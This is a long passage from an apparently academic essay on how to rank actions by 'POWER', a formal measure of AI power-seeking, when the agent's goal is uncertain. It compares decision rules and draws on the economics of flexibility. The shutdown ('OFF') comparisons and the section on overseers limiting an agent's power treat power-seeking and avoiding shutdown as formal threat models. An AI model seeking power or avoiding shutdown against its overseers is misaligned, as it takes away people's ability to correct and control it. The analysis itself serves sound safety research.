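Like SPLIT, RANK has POWER between that of VETO and BOOST when θ is 0 and when θ is 1, so maximality keeps it. But RANK has the highest POWER of the three available actions when θ is between 1/2 and 3/4, so E-admissibility keeps it too. RANK is a good compromise between avoiding a bad outcome and securing a good one, while SPLIT is a faulty way of choosing between VETO and BOOST at random.

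Here too, a higher average doesn't predict choice. No agent covered by these priors would choose RANK, because agents with two good outcomes prefer VETO and agents with one prefer BOOST.

The example also shows that whether the credal set includes mixtures of its priors, a disputed choice that made no difference to lower and upper POWER, can matter for E-admissibility once there are three actions. If the set contains only the priors with θ = 0 and θ = 1, RANK never comes first, so it is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because adding mixtures of priors doesn't change any lower difference.

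In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane apply Levi's rule to sets of priors, whether or not the sets include mixtures of their members. They prove that for any two different sets, there is a finite list of options from which the rule keeps different options depending on which set is used. They see this sensitivity as an advantage for anyone who leaves out mixtures to preserve independence. But an observer who doesn't know whether to include mixtures has to make one more decision that can change the result.

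### Adding and removing actions

E-admissibility keeps SPLIT when the only other action on the list is VETO or when it is BOOST, but drops SPLIT when all three are on the list. Bradley counts this against E-admissibility because he thinks an option that is acceptable in each of two lists should remain acceptable in the combined list. Maximality always meets this condition, since it compares actions in pairs. Levi replies that the failure makes sense when probabilities are indeterminate, because choosing SPLIT over VETO requires only one prior that favors it, and choosing SPLIT over BOOST can rely on a different one.

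Both rules do meet the opposite condition, that an action which survives still survives when other actions are removed from the list. So if an observer overlooks some of the agent's actions, the shortlist may include extra actions, but it will still contain every listed action that belongs there.

An action may also stay on the shortlist with very little in its favour. Suppose θ can be anything from 0 to 0.67. BOOST has more POWER than VETO only when θ is above 2/3, and then by at most 0.001. At lower values of θ, VETO leads by as much as 0.2. Both rules still keep BOOST. Bradley gives a similar example of an "almost dominated" bet and admits that maximality doesn't remove it. He concludes that we should take maximality as a reason to reject the options it removes, but not as an endorsement of those it keeps.

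The shortlist can also be too long to help. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) notes that maximality can return anything from one option to all of them, and proposes rules that limit the number returned. A limit makes the result easier to use, but an action may then be left out only because the limit was reached.

### What each rule costs to compute

Once the observer has calculated each action's payoff under every candidate goal, they only need to solve a series of linear programs. The table gives the number of programs for k actions.

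| Rule and method | Linear programs | With ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | k | 10 |
| Interval dominance | 2k − 1 | 19 |
| Maximality, every pair in both directions | k(k − 1) | 90 |
| Maximality, after sorting | k − 1 to k(k − 1)/2 | 9 to 45 |
| Maximality, one large program per action | k | 10 |
| E-admissibility | k | 10 |

The sorting method comes from *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019). It sorts the options by their expected payoff under any one prior in the set. The top option is E-admissible, so it is also maximal. Each option does no better under the chosen prior than those above it, so it can't outrank them, and the program compares it only with them. With k options, this takes k − 1 comparisons if just one is maximal and k(k − 1)/2 if all are. Each comparison can stop as soon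 as the sign of the lower difference is clear.

Nakharutai and colleagues tested the method on random problems with up to 256 options and 64 possible outcomes, and it was the fastest in every case. The method with one large program per option was about ten times slower, because the size of each program grows with the number of options. Troffaes had suggested using interval dominance first to remove some options quickly. This sped up the large-program method, but for the pairwise methods the extra step took more time than it saved.

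Early stopping saves time less reliably for the simpler rules. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (*Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance*, 2021) found that it helped when the number of constraints defining the credal set was no greater than the numbers of options and outcomes, but not when there were many more constraints.

An action is E-admissible if some prior in the credal set gives it at least as much POWER as each rival, and a linear program can check whether such a prior exists. Each action needs only one program, but that program has to include all the rivals, so it can take a lot of computation when the list of actions is very long. *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022), which chooses among possible rankings of labels, describes the E-admissible set as harder to compute than the maximal one.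 If the observer also wants the acceptable randomized choices, Troffaes puts the worst case at k! programs, which is over 3.6 million for ten actions.

Maximality is much easier to check when the credal set has only a few extreme points. One action outranks another exactly when it has more POWER under every extreme point, so the observer can read the maximal actions from a table of POWER values. E-admissibility still requires a search through the mixtures of those points, because an action such as RANK may have the most POWER only under a mixture. An observer who has left the mixtures out of the set must instead check the original priors one by one.

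## Worst-case, best-case and regret rules

Maximality and E-admissibility both keep VETO and BOOST, because each has more POWER than the other under some priors. An observer who wants a definite ranking can turn to rules that give every action a single score. Decision theorists commonly use four of them. All four follow the priors when the priors agree, but they do not agree with one another about VETO and BOOST. (The calculations below that name no source are worked out here.)

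### Four ways to score an action

*Gamma-maximin* ranks actions by lower POWER, and *Gamma-maximax* ranks them by upper POWER. The gamma stands for the set of priors, not the discount rate. Troffaes compares Gamma-maximin to a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the player. If the set contains every distribution, Gamma-maximin becomes Abraham Wald's older maximin rule, which ranks options only by their worst possible payoff.

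The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, in a series of short notes for the Cowles Commission, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The Hurwicz score of an action is

α · (lower POWER) + (1−α) · (upper POWER),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the observer chooses.

*Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in the same year, looks at how far an action falls short of the best one available:

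regret of a = the maximum, over all p in M, of (the highest POWER of any available action under p − the POWER of a under p).

The action with the smallest regret ranks first.

For VETO and BOOST, let θ again be the probability that only one of the three outcomes is good, so two are good with probability 1 − θ. The credal set contains a prior for every θ from 0 to 1.

| | VETO | BOOST | Ranked higher |
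|---|---|---|---|
| POWER if two outcomes are good | 1 | 0.8 | VETO |
| POWER if one outcome is good | 0.5 | 0.6 | BOOST |
| Gamma-maximin | 0.5 | 0.6 | BOOST |
| Gamma-maximax | 1 | 0.8 | VETO |
| Hurwicz score | 1 − 0.5α | 0.8 − 0.2α | VETO if α < 2/3 |
| Regret | 0.1 | 0.2 | VETO |

The Hurwicz scores are equal at α = 2/3, which is also the value of θ at which VETO and BOOST have equal POWER. The two values match because an agent with two good outcomes can do at least as well in any situation as an agent with one. On this credal set, every situation therefore has its lower POWER at θ = 1 and its upper POWER at θ = 0, and its Hurwicz score is its POWER under the prior with θ = α. An observer who adopted a set of priors because they could not defend a value for θ now has to defend a value for α. Gamma-maximin sets α = 1, which is equivalent to being certain that the agent has only one good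 outcome.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, study the same problem for a firm that faces either a recession or a boom. If every payoff in the recession is below every payoff in the boom, the worst-case rule ignores the boom. They show that the axioms John Milnor used to justify the rule don't support it in this case, because a rule that ignores the recession also satisfies them. The axioms single out the worst-case rule only if the payoff ranges overlap and one further axiom is added.

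### The case for the worst case

The best-known argument for Gamma-maximin starts from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and urn B holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People can bet $100 on the color of a ball drawn from either urn. They typically don't care which color they bet on, but prefer betting on urn A. No single probability of red for urn B explains this, because if red and black are equally good bets there, each must have probability 1/2, just as in urn A.

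Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the preference by saying that people have too little information about urn B to form one prior, so they consider several and look at the lowest expected payoff. If the chance of red could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest expected payoff of a bet on either color is $40 for urn B, compared with $50 for urn A.

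They also derive the rule from axioms. Most of these are standard, such as the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. Two are distinctive:

- *Certainty independence*: mixing two options in the same proportion with an option whose payoff is the same in every case doesn't change which of the two is better.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

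Anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms ranks options by lower expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. The ordinary independence axiom is stronger than certainty independence because it applies to mixtures with any option. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the ordinary axiom because it ignores hedging. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from urn B gives exactly a 1/2 chance of winning, whatever is in the urn.

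Gamma-maximin favors hedging, which makes sense for someone placing bets but has an odd effect on power. The earlier action leads with equal chance to terminal state A or terminal state B, and the agent might value only A or only B. Each state has lower POWER 0, while the action has POWER 1/2 under every prior. Gamma-maximin therefore ranks the action above A and above B, though no prior gives the action more POWER than both states.

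A second argument comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that also scores actions by lower expectations. It starts from the premise that a real agent can't have a complete model of the world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated. If none of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses is true, the agent may become confident in a false one. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over the uncertainties it has probabilities for and assumes the worst about the rest. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that this has the mathematical structure of a game, but that the "opponent" only represents the agent's aversion to uncertainty it can't quantify.

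In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent and tested it on repeated choices between two arms. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm more likely to give the reward also had a small chance of losing 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

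When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret (its loss compared with the best policy for the actual world) was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent that knew the 99% figure. A Bayesian agent that thought the figure was 1% had a median regret of about 610. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

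These results concern an agent that knows what it wants and is unsure about the world. In the POWER calculation, the agent knows its goal and the observer doesn't, so nobody in the model chooses under the uncertainty that the credal set represents. The argument carries over better to a designer who has to equip an agent before learning what its task will be. In that case, lower POWER measures how well the agent can do on average under the least favorable prior.

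### Agreement is kept, disagreement is overruled

Gamma-maximin never contradicts the unanimous ordering. Suppose that a has more POWER than b under every prior, by at least some D > 0, and let p be the prior that gives a its lower POWER. Then

lower POWER of a = E_p[g_a] ≥ E_p[g_b] + D ≥ lower POWER of b + D.

So Gamma-maximin also ranks a above b. Gamma-maximax does too, by the same reasoning starting from the prior that gives b its upper POWER. Since both bounds are higher for a, its Hurwicz score is also higher. Minimax regret gives the same ranking because, under every prior, b falls short of the best action by at least D more than a does.

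The converse fails, since these rules also rank pairs about which the priors disagree. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) treat unanimity and the worst-case rule as two standards that one person can hold at the same time. A choice is *objectively rational* if the person can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others can't convince the person that it is wrong. They model objective rationality by unanimity among the priors and subjective rationality by lower expectations. Because the person eventually has to decide, the worst-case ranking settles the comparisons that unanimity leaves open.

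The axiom that fills the gaps with the worst case in particular is called Caution. It applies when a person compares an uncertain option with one that has a constant payoff. Unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every prior, the person must rank the constant one at least as high.

In the case of power, one constant option is an action that gives the agent absolute power with probability 0.55 and its worst outcome with probability 0.45. If utilities run from 0 to 1, this action is worth 0.55 whatever the agent's goal. VETO is worth only 0.5 if just one outcome is good, so Caution implies that the action must count as at least as powerful as VETO.

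Gilboa and colleagues admit that Caution is a demanding assumption and mention the common complaint that judging an option by its worst case is unreasonable. Without Caution, the observer could use all the priors to check for unanimity but only some of them to find the worst case. If the smaller set limits θ to between 0.2 and 0.6, VETO's lower POWER is 0.70 and BOOST's is 0.68, so the ranking reverses. If the smaller set contains only one prior, the observer ranks options by ordinary POWER under that prior.

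An observer who wants to persuade others that an action seeks power needs the objective standard, which the worst-case ranking does not meet when the priors disagree. Troffaes points out that Gamma-maximin and Gamma-maximax usually select a single option even in complete ignorance. Learning more can overturn that choice. For example, Gamma-maximin favors BOOST when θ can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but once the observer learns that θ is at most 1/2, it favors VETO, by 0.75 to 0.70. By contrast, a ranking that every prior in the set supports still holds whichever priors are removed.

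### A different baseline reverses the ranking

If three outcomes are equally likely and an agent finds two of them good, it has a 2/3 chance of getting a good one even with no control. Raw POWER includes this 2/3, although it reflects how easy the agent's goal is, not what the agent can do. Oberman's complaint that POWER mixes control with luck applies here. An obvious remedy is to measure power as the gain over a uniform lottery, which is worth 2/3 if two outcomes are good and 1/3 if one is.

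| Gain over a uniform lottery | VETO | BOOST |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes good | 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 | 4/5 − 2/3 = 2/15 |
| One outcome good | 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 | 3/5 − 1/3 = 4/15 |
| Worst case | 1/6 | 2/15 |
| Best case | 1/3 | 4/15 |

Gamma-maximin now ranks VETO above BOOST, reversing its earlier ranking, even though the situations, goals and priors are unchanged. VETO also now has the higher Hurwicz score for every α, so there is no longer a threshold at 2/3.

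VETO still leads by 1/5 if two outcomes are good, and BOOST still leads by 1/10 if one is. In general, let h(R) be any amount that depends only on the agent's goal and not on the action. Subtracting it from both payoffs gives

E_p[(g_a − h) − (g_b − h)] = E_p[g_a − g_b],

so the difference between the actions stays the same under every prior. The unanimous ordering, maximality and E-admissibility use only these differences, so the baseline can't affect them. Minimax regret is safe for the same reason.

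Lower POWER is different because each action can have its own worst prior. BOOST's raw POWER is lowest when one outcome is good, but its gain over the lottery is lowest when two are. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the worst-case ranking if the baseline has the same expected value under every prior in the set, because it then lowers all the scores equally. The theory behind the rule guarantees no more than this, since Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof only covers adding the same amount to an option's payoffs in every case, which raises its score by that amount.

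The problem affects every pair on which the priors disagree. Suppose a has more POWER than b under at least one prior, and use a as the baseline. Then a scores 0 under every prior, while the worst-case score of b, the minimum of E_p[g_b − g_a], is negative, so Gamma-maximin ranks a first. If b has more POWER under some other prior, using b as the baseline puts b first. Only unanimous rankings are unaffected, because Gamma-maximin ranks a above b for every possible baseline exactly when the lower difference is positive. The choice of baseline can therefore change every ranking that Gamma-maximin adds to the unanimous ones.

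Decision theorists have long known that Wald's and Hurwicz's rules violate a condition called "bonus invariance" in TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010). The condition requires that adding the same bonus to every option's payoff in one state of the world should not change your choice. Milnor (1951), also titled *Games Against Nature*, is an early axiomatic study of such rules.

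The slides treat this condition as less important than some others, which may be right when the payoffs are one person's money or welfare. A person who is already poor in a recession has some reason to care more about losses there, so the level matters as well as the difference. Levels of POWER under different goals don't have that meaning. To say that a hard-to-please agent with 0.5 is worse off than an easily pleased agent with 0.8, we have to compare the satisfactions of two different agents, and their behavior doesn't determine where to put the zero for each. This seems a decisive reason not to use Gamma-maximin on raw POWER without an independent argument for the baseline.

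### Regret depends on the other actions

Minimax regret passes the baseline test because, under each prior, it compares every action with the best one available. But that baseline changes with the list of actions. For example, we could add an action called SURGE, which raises one outcome of the agent's choice to probability 4/5 and leaves 1/10 for each of the others. SURGE is worth 0.9 if two outcomes are good and 0.8 if one is.

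| Action | Shortfall, two good | Shortfall, one good | Regret | Regret without SURGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VETO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| BOOST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SURGE | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | – |

SURGE ranks first, which is reasonable, but its presence also moves BOOST above VETO, although neither of those actions has changed. Puppe and Schlag show that adding an action doesn't affect how regret ranks the others if the new action is never the only best one in a state. SURGE doesn't meet this condition, because it is the only best action when one outcome is good. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this kind of dependence on the list of available actions to detect from people's choices that they face uncertainty they can't quantify.

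An observer could avoid the problem by calculating regret for two actions at a time. If the credal set has two extreme points, this amounts to comparing POWER under an equal mixture of them, which is one more way of picking a single prior unannounced. With three extreme points, the pairwise rankings can go in a circle. Suppose three actions have these POWER values:

| Action | Prior 1 | Prior 2 | Prior 3 |
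|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Action a leads b by as much as 0.2 and trails it by at most 0.1, so a has less regret than b. In the same way, b ranks above c, and c above a. The observer must either let the other actions influence each comparison or accept that "seeks more power than" can form a cycle.

Regret can be calculated before or after averaging over goals. The definition above averages first, comparing actions by their POWER under each prior. *Expected regret* finds the shortfall for each goal and then averages the shortfalls. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, by Halpern and Leung, extends this method by giving each distribution a weight for its significance. If θ lies between 0.6 and 0.75, VETO's POWER is at most 0.025 below BOOST's and BOOST's is at most 0.02 below VETO's, so BOOST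 ranks higher. Under expected regret, the largest average shortfall is 0.075 for VETO and 0.08 for BOOST, so VETO ranks higher.

Puppe and Schlag also discuss *maximin joy*, a mirror image of minimax regret that measures how far each option is above the worst one available. It can't rank two actions whose order depends on the prior, because each is the worst available under some prior and so both score 0.

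### OFF and ON under wide sets

Gamma-maximin ties OFF and ON if the credal set includes a prior under which OFF has POWER 0 and a prior under which ON has POWER 0, since POWER can't be negative. These can be the same prior, such as certainty that every state has reward 0. The table shows the results for four of the sets from earlier sections.

| Priors in the set | Gamma-maximin | Gamma-maximax | Minimax regret | Unanimous ordering |
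|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, shutdown and their mixtures | OFF | OFF | OFF | unranked |
| The same, with a prior that rewards only one place in ON | tie | tie | tie | unranked |
| Half uniform, half any other prior | ON | ON | ON | unranked |
| Independent rewards from one unknown distribution | tie | tie | ON | ON, weakly |

In the last row, both states have the interval [0,1], so their Hurwicz scores are also equal for every α. Minimax regret can distinguish them, because the maximum regret is 0 for ON and 1/4 for OFF.

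The tie can occur even when ON is strictly ahead under every prior. If each state independently has reward 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and p can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, ON is always ahead, but both lower bounds are 0. This does not conflict with the earlier proof, which assumes a lead of at least a fixed D. Ruling out extreme values of p breaks the tie, and so does rescaling every goal to run from 0 to 1.

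The first row may be more troubling than the ties. All three scoring rules rank shutdown as the more power-seeking move, while the unanimous ordering leaves OFF and ON unranked. ON's lower POWER is 0 because an agent in ON can't shut down, and the set includes a prior under which the agent wants only to shut down.

### Whose worst case?

Gamma-maximin guards against the agent having little power, which is the bad case for the agent and for a designer who wants it to succeed. Someone overseeing the agent usually worries that an action will give it more power than expected. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the precautionary principle as judging a policy by the opinion of the most pessimistic expert. If experts disagree about how much power an AI system would gain, the overseer should treat the one with the highest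 estimate as the most pessimistic. A cautious overseer should therefore look at upper POWER, and Gamma-maximax, the optimist's rule for the agent, is the cautious rule for the overseer.

The two kinds of caution rank the power of VETO and BOOST in opposite orders, but both lead to choosing BOOST. A designer who wants to guarantee the agent some power would choose BOOST because its lower POWER, 0.6, is higher than VETO's. An overseer who wants to limit the agent's power would also choose BOOST because its upper POWER, 0.8, is lower than VETO's, making VETO the more power-seeking action by that measure.

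Upper POWER has the baseline problem too, though three outcomes are too few to show it. With five outcomes, Tarsney's version of BOOST gives one outcome probability 3/7 and each of the others 1/7, and VETO still rules one out. Across all symmetric priors on goals that run from 0 to 1, VETO's upper POWER is 1 and BOOST's is 6/7, so the overseer would worry more about VETO. If POWER is measured as the gain over a uniform lottery, the upper values are 1/5 for VETO and 8/35 for BOOST, so the overseer would worry more about BOOST instead.

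A high upper POWER also doesn't mean that the agent is dangerous. OFF's upper POWER of 1 comes from the shutdown prior, and few overseers would worry about an agent that wants only to be off. They fear an agent that has a lot of power and uses it against them. That case depends on which goals would be harmful, and neither bound on POWER takes this into account.

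## The same rankings in the economics of flexibility and freedom of choice

Economists had studied the formal problem behind POWER long before anyone applied it to AI. Suppose you have to choose a restaurant months before a dinner. You don't know what you will feel like eating, so you compare whole menus now and pick a dish on the night. An agent's situation resembles a menu because it limits what the agent can still bring about, and an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal is in the position of someone comparing menus without knowing the diner's taste. (The calculations below that name no source are worked out here.)

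### Why a longer menu can be worth more

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who find a menu at least as good as any part of it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Diners who already know their taste never strictly prefer the combined menu, because their favorite dish on it is also on one of the two original menus. A strict preference for the combined menu therefore indicates uncertainty about future taste.

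Kreps also assumed that the ranking is complete and transitive, and that if some dishes add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu grows. A diner who meets these conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

V(x) = Σ_s max_{b∈x} U(b, s),

where each s is a possible future taste and U(b, s) is the value of dish b to someone with that taste.

We can't tell from the ranking which tastes the diner has in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with three dishes and a diner who always prefers the longer menu. The diner may have three possible tastes, each of which values a different dish at 1 and the others at 0, so a menu's value is its number of dishes. The ranking also fits three tastes that order the dishes 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 3-2-1, and value them at 2, 1 and 0 in that order. Menus with one,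 two and three dishes are then worth 3, 5 and 6, so the diner still prefers longer menus.

Dekel and colleagues solve the problem by letting the items on a menu be lotteries over dishes. For example, suppose a menu offers dish 1 or a coin flip between dishes 2 and 3. Adding a coin flip between dishes 1 and 2 is worthless if each taste values only one dish. With the other three tastes, it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because someone with the ranking 2-1-3 would choose it. If every possible taste follows expected utility theory, the diner's ranking of such menus determines the set of tastes.

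### The match with POWER

Lotteries also make it possible to mix menus. A half-and-half mixture of menus x and y contains every lottery that gives an even chance of some item from x and some item from y. The main axiom in Dekel and colleagues' theory, *Independence*, requires that if x is better than y, then mixing each of them with a third menu in the same proportions leaves the mixture with x better. Together with a few milder conditions, including that larger menus are never worse, Independence holds exactly when the diner ranks menus by

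W(x) = ∫ max_{β∈x} u(β) dμ(u),

where β is a lottery on the menu, u is a possible taste and μ is a distribution over tastes. Turner and colleagues write POWER in the same form, as the expected value of a maximum.

| Choice between menus | POWER |
|---|---|
| Dish | State of the environment |
| Lottery: a probability for each dish | Option: the share of the discounted future spent in each state |
| Menu | All the options available from a state |
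| Taste u | Reward function R |
| Distribution μ over tastes | Goal prior |
| Picking the best item once the taste is known | Following the best policy for a known goal |
| Mixture of menus | Action with an uncertain result |

The last row holds because an agent can plan a different option for each state it might reach. With a single prior, Independence therefore means that if s has more POWER than t, an action that leads to s with probability 1/2 seeks more POWER than one that leads to t with probability 1/2, provided both otherwise lead to the same third state.

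Dekel and colleagues warn that the weights in μ are not yet meaningful probabilities, because doubling the values in one taste and halving its weight leaves the ranking of menus unchanged. The same trade-off between a goal's scale and its probability arose in choosing priors for POWER. Dekel and colleagues suggest putting all tastes on one scale by using something the diner values equally whatever the taste turns out to be, such as money. An AI agent whose goals are unknown has no obvious equivalent of money. Ahn and Sarver (2013) show that one can also recover probabilities and amounts of utility by observing what people later choose from their menus.

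### Taking the minimum over a set of distributions

Dekel and colleagues ended by asking for an example of sensible behavior that their axioms exclude, like the one Ellsberg gave with his urns for the standard theory of choice. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, responded with the example of a person who knows that their picture of the future is missing details.

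One of their examples is an investor who can list economic and political factors that affect returns. Even if the investor can assign a probability to each factor, these probabilities don't determine a single distribution over returns, because the same factor can occur with many different returns. In the extreme case, the investor knows only that "something will happen", which is consistent with every distribution.

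Epstein and colleagues argue that such a person will value hedging. The person may act as if a hostile nature will fill in the missing details after they have chosen. Nature can then pick details that are bad for whichever of β and γ they chose. A mixture of the two is harder to spoil if the coin toss comes after nature's move, because details that are bad for β may be good for γ. The person can therefore be indifferent between β and γ but prefer the mixture to either, which violates Independence.

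In the resulting formula, a menu is worth the lowest expected value that its best item has under any distribution π in a set Π of distributions over tastes:

W(x) = min_{π∈Π} E_π[max_{β∈x} u(β)].

If we replace tastes with goals and Π with a credal set, this becomes lower POWER. The earlier action that leads to terminal state A or B with equal probability is an example of hedging. Its lower POWER is 1/2, while each state on its own has a lower POWER of 0.

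The timing of the coin toss is also why averaging the states' lower bounds gives the wrong answer for that action. The average, 0, would be right only if nature chose the goal after seeing how the coin landed.

Epstein and colleagues keep the requirements that the ranking be complete and transitive and that larger menus never be worse. They also keep *Indifference to Randomization*, which says that being able to toss a coin between items on the menu adds nothing. This is reasonable if people know their taste by the time they choose, because no lottery between two items can then be better than both. Two weaker conditions replace Independence:

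- *Preference Convexity*: if x is at least as good as y, a mixture of the two is at least as good as y.
- *Certainty Independence*: mixing two menus with a menu whose value is certain doesn't change their order.

The menus whose value is certain offer a free choice of any outcome with probability p, and otherwise give the worst outcome. In the language of power, this is absolute power with probability p. It has the same value under every goal only if all goals run from 0 to 1 and agree on which outcome is worst, so Epstein and colleagues add an axiom that fixes the worst outcome in advance. They call this "excess baggage", and for POWER it is a serious restriction. OFF can't be the worst outcome if one of the possible goals is to be off, so the environment would need another state that every possible agent most wants to avoid.

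Even a complete ranking of menus doesn't determine the set Π. Epstein and colleagues prove only that there is a smallest set that fits. For example, suppose outcome X is worth 1, outcome Z is worth 0, and the value of outcome Y is uncertain. Under prior p, Y is certainly worth 1/2, while under prior q it is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent will know Y's value when it chooses and can ignore that knowledge, so every menu is worth at least as much under q as under p. Adding q to a set that contains p therefore never changes any menu's lower POWER.

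Adding q to the set can change the unanimous ordering even though it leaves every menu's lower POWER the same. Suppose one menu offers Y for certain or a 3/4 chance of X and Z otherwise, while another offers only a 4/5 chance of X and Z otherwise. The menus are worth 0.75 and 0.8 under p, and 0.875 and 0.8 under q. If the set contains only p, the second menu ranks higher. If it also contains q, neither menu ranks higher under both priors, although the lower bounds are still 0.75 and 0.8. So knowing the lower POWER of every conceivable menu is not enough to work out which rankings hold under every prior in the set.

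### Uncertainty that remains after the menu is chosen

Epstein and colleagues also consider people who expect to remain unsure of their taste when they choose from the menu. These people learn only that their taste belongs to some set U, and they judge each item by the worst taste in that set:

W(x) = ∫ max_{β∈x} min_{u∈U} u(β) dμ(U).

The minimum now comes inside the maximum, so the chooser must pick one item that does tolerably well under every taste in U. Indifference to Randomization fails, because a coin toss between two items can protect against the worst taste. To describe this behavior, Epstein and colleagues consider rankings of lotteries over menus as well as of menus, and fix a best outcome in addition to a worst one. With these additions, the ranking determines μ uniquely.

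Suppose only one of the two places in ON has reward, and the agent can't find out which. Staying in either place is worth 0 in the worst case, while choosing one by coin toss is worth 1/2 in expectation. An agent without a coin can alternate between the places, which guarantees γ/(1+γ), or about 0.47 when γ = 0.9. If the agent knew its goal, as POWER assumes, it would go to the place with reward and get 1. Lower POWER therefore overstates what an agent can guarantee while it is unsure of its goal.

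### Effective freedom

Other economists wanted to measure how much freedom a menu gives a person, not just predict which menu the person would choose. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) reviews their proposals. Counting the options ignores how good they are. Judging a menu only by its best option ignores the others, which seems wrong if the person might come to prefer one of them.

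Foster's solution, from the 1993 paper *Notes on Effective Freedom*, starts with a list of preferences the person might turn out to have. Menu A offers at least as much *effective freedom* as menu B if, under every preference on the list, the best item in A is at least as good as the best item in B. It offers strictly more if its best item is also better than B's under at least one of those preferences. When the list contains a single preference, this means comparing the menus' best items. When the list contains every possible preference, A ranks at least as high as B only if A includes everything in B.

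The preferences can disagree about every pair of items and still agree about menus. In Foster's example, Kamala is sometimes in the mood for Bollywood films with dancing and sometimes for ones with fights. On dance nights she ranks four films w, x, y, z from best to worst, and on fight nights she reverses the order. A menu of w and z offers her more effective freedom than a menu of x and y, because it contains her favorite film in either mood.

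Effective freedom is closely related to the unanimous ordering. Foster describes Kenneth Arrow's proposal to give each possible preference a utility function and a probability, and to score a menu by the expected utility of its best item. This has the same form as POWER with a single prior. Foster notes that menu A scores at least as high as menu B under every possible set of probabilities exactly when A has at least as much effective freedom as B. If A's best item is at least as good as B's under each preference, it is also at least as good on average. Conversely, if B's best item is better under even one preference, B scores higher under the prior that puts all its probability on that preference.

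Foster also suggests checking whether a comparison holds for a smaller set of probabilities, which is how the unanimous ordering works with an ordinary credal set. Foster's strict ranking is easier to satisfy than a positive lower difference. For example, the fork that leads to OFF or either place in ON has strictly more effective freedom than OFF, even though the two tie if the agent wants only to be off.

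Effective freedom uses only the order of the items under each preference, so it never compares amounts of value across goals. Multiplying one goal's rewards by ten, or measuring them from a different baseline, has no effect. With a smaller credal set, the scale does matter. VETO beats BOOST by 0.2 if two outcomes are good and loses by 0.1 if only one is. It therefore has more POWER under every prior that gives the second case a probability of at most 0.6. If we multiply the rewards in the second case by ten, VETO has more POWER only when that probability is below 1/6, so these priors no longer all rank VETO above BOOST.

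Effective freedom can't use evidence about which goals are likely, so one eccentric goal on the list can block a ranking, however improbable it is. The ranking also doesn't show whether a menu is slightly better or much better. Finally, ordering the outcomes isn't enough to compare risky situations such as VETO and BOOST, where the comparison depends on how good the middle outcome is. We can solve this last problem by listing preferences over lotteries, which still doesn't require comparing one goal's values with another's.

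Foster's method can rank any two menus. It scores each menu by counting all the items in the world that are no better than something on the menu, whichever preference applies. In Kamala's case, the menu of w and z scores 4 and the menu of x and y scores 2. But the score depends on which films are on the list, just as other counts of options depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities.

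Amartya Sen proposed a stricter test, in which a single item in A must be at least as good as everything in B under every preference. This suits people who have to choose an item before they learn their preference. It can't rank Kamala's two menus, since no film is her favorite in both moods. Adding y to the menu of w and z may be useful to someone who must choose before learning their preference, because y is a safe compromise, as RANK was between VETO and BOOST. It adds nothing if Kamala knows her mood when she chooses.

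### A chooser's preferences and an observer's score

In Kreps's theory and the models that build on it, the same person ranks the menus and later chooses from them. This person has a reason to keep options open because they are uncertain about their future tastes. The paper *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* studies people who follow the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open", and finds that even the slightest indecisiveness makes them prefer flexibility.

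In POWER, the uncertainty about the agent's goal is the observer's. An agent that knows it wants to be in ON's first place gains nothing from access to the second, even though that access raises its POWER. The economic theorems therefore don't show that agents with fixed, known goals will seek power. They would apply more directly to an agent that expected its goals to change and cared about satisfying the new ones. Such an agent might rank situations by POWER under its own prior, or by lower POWER if it met Epstein and colleagues' axioms.

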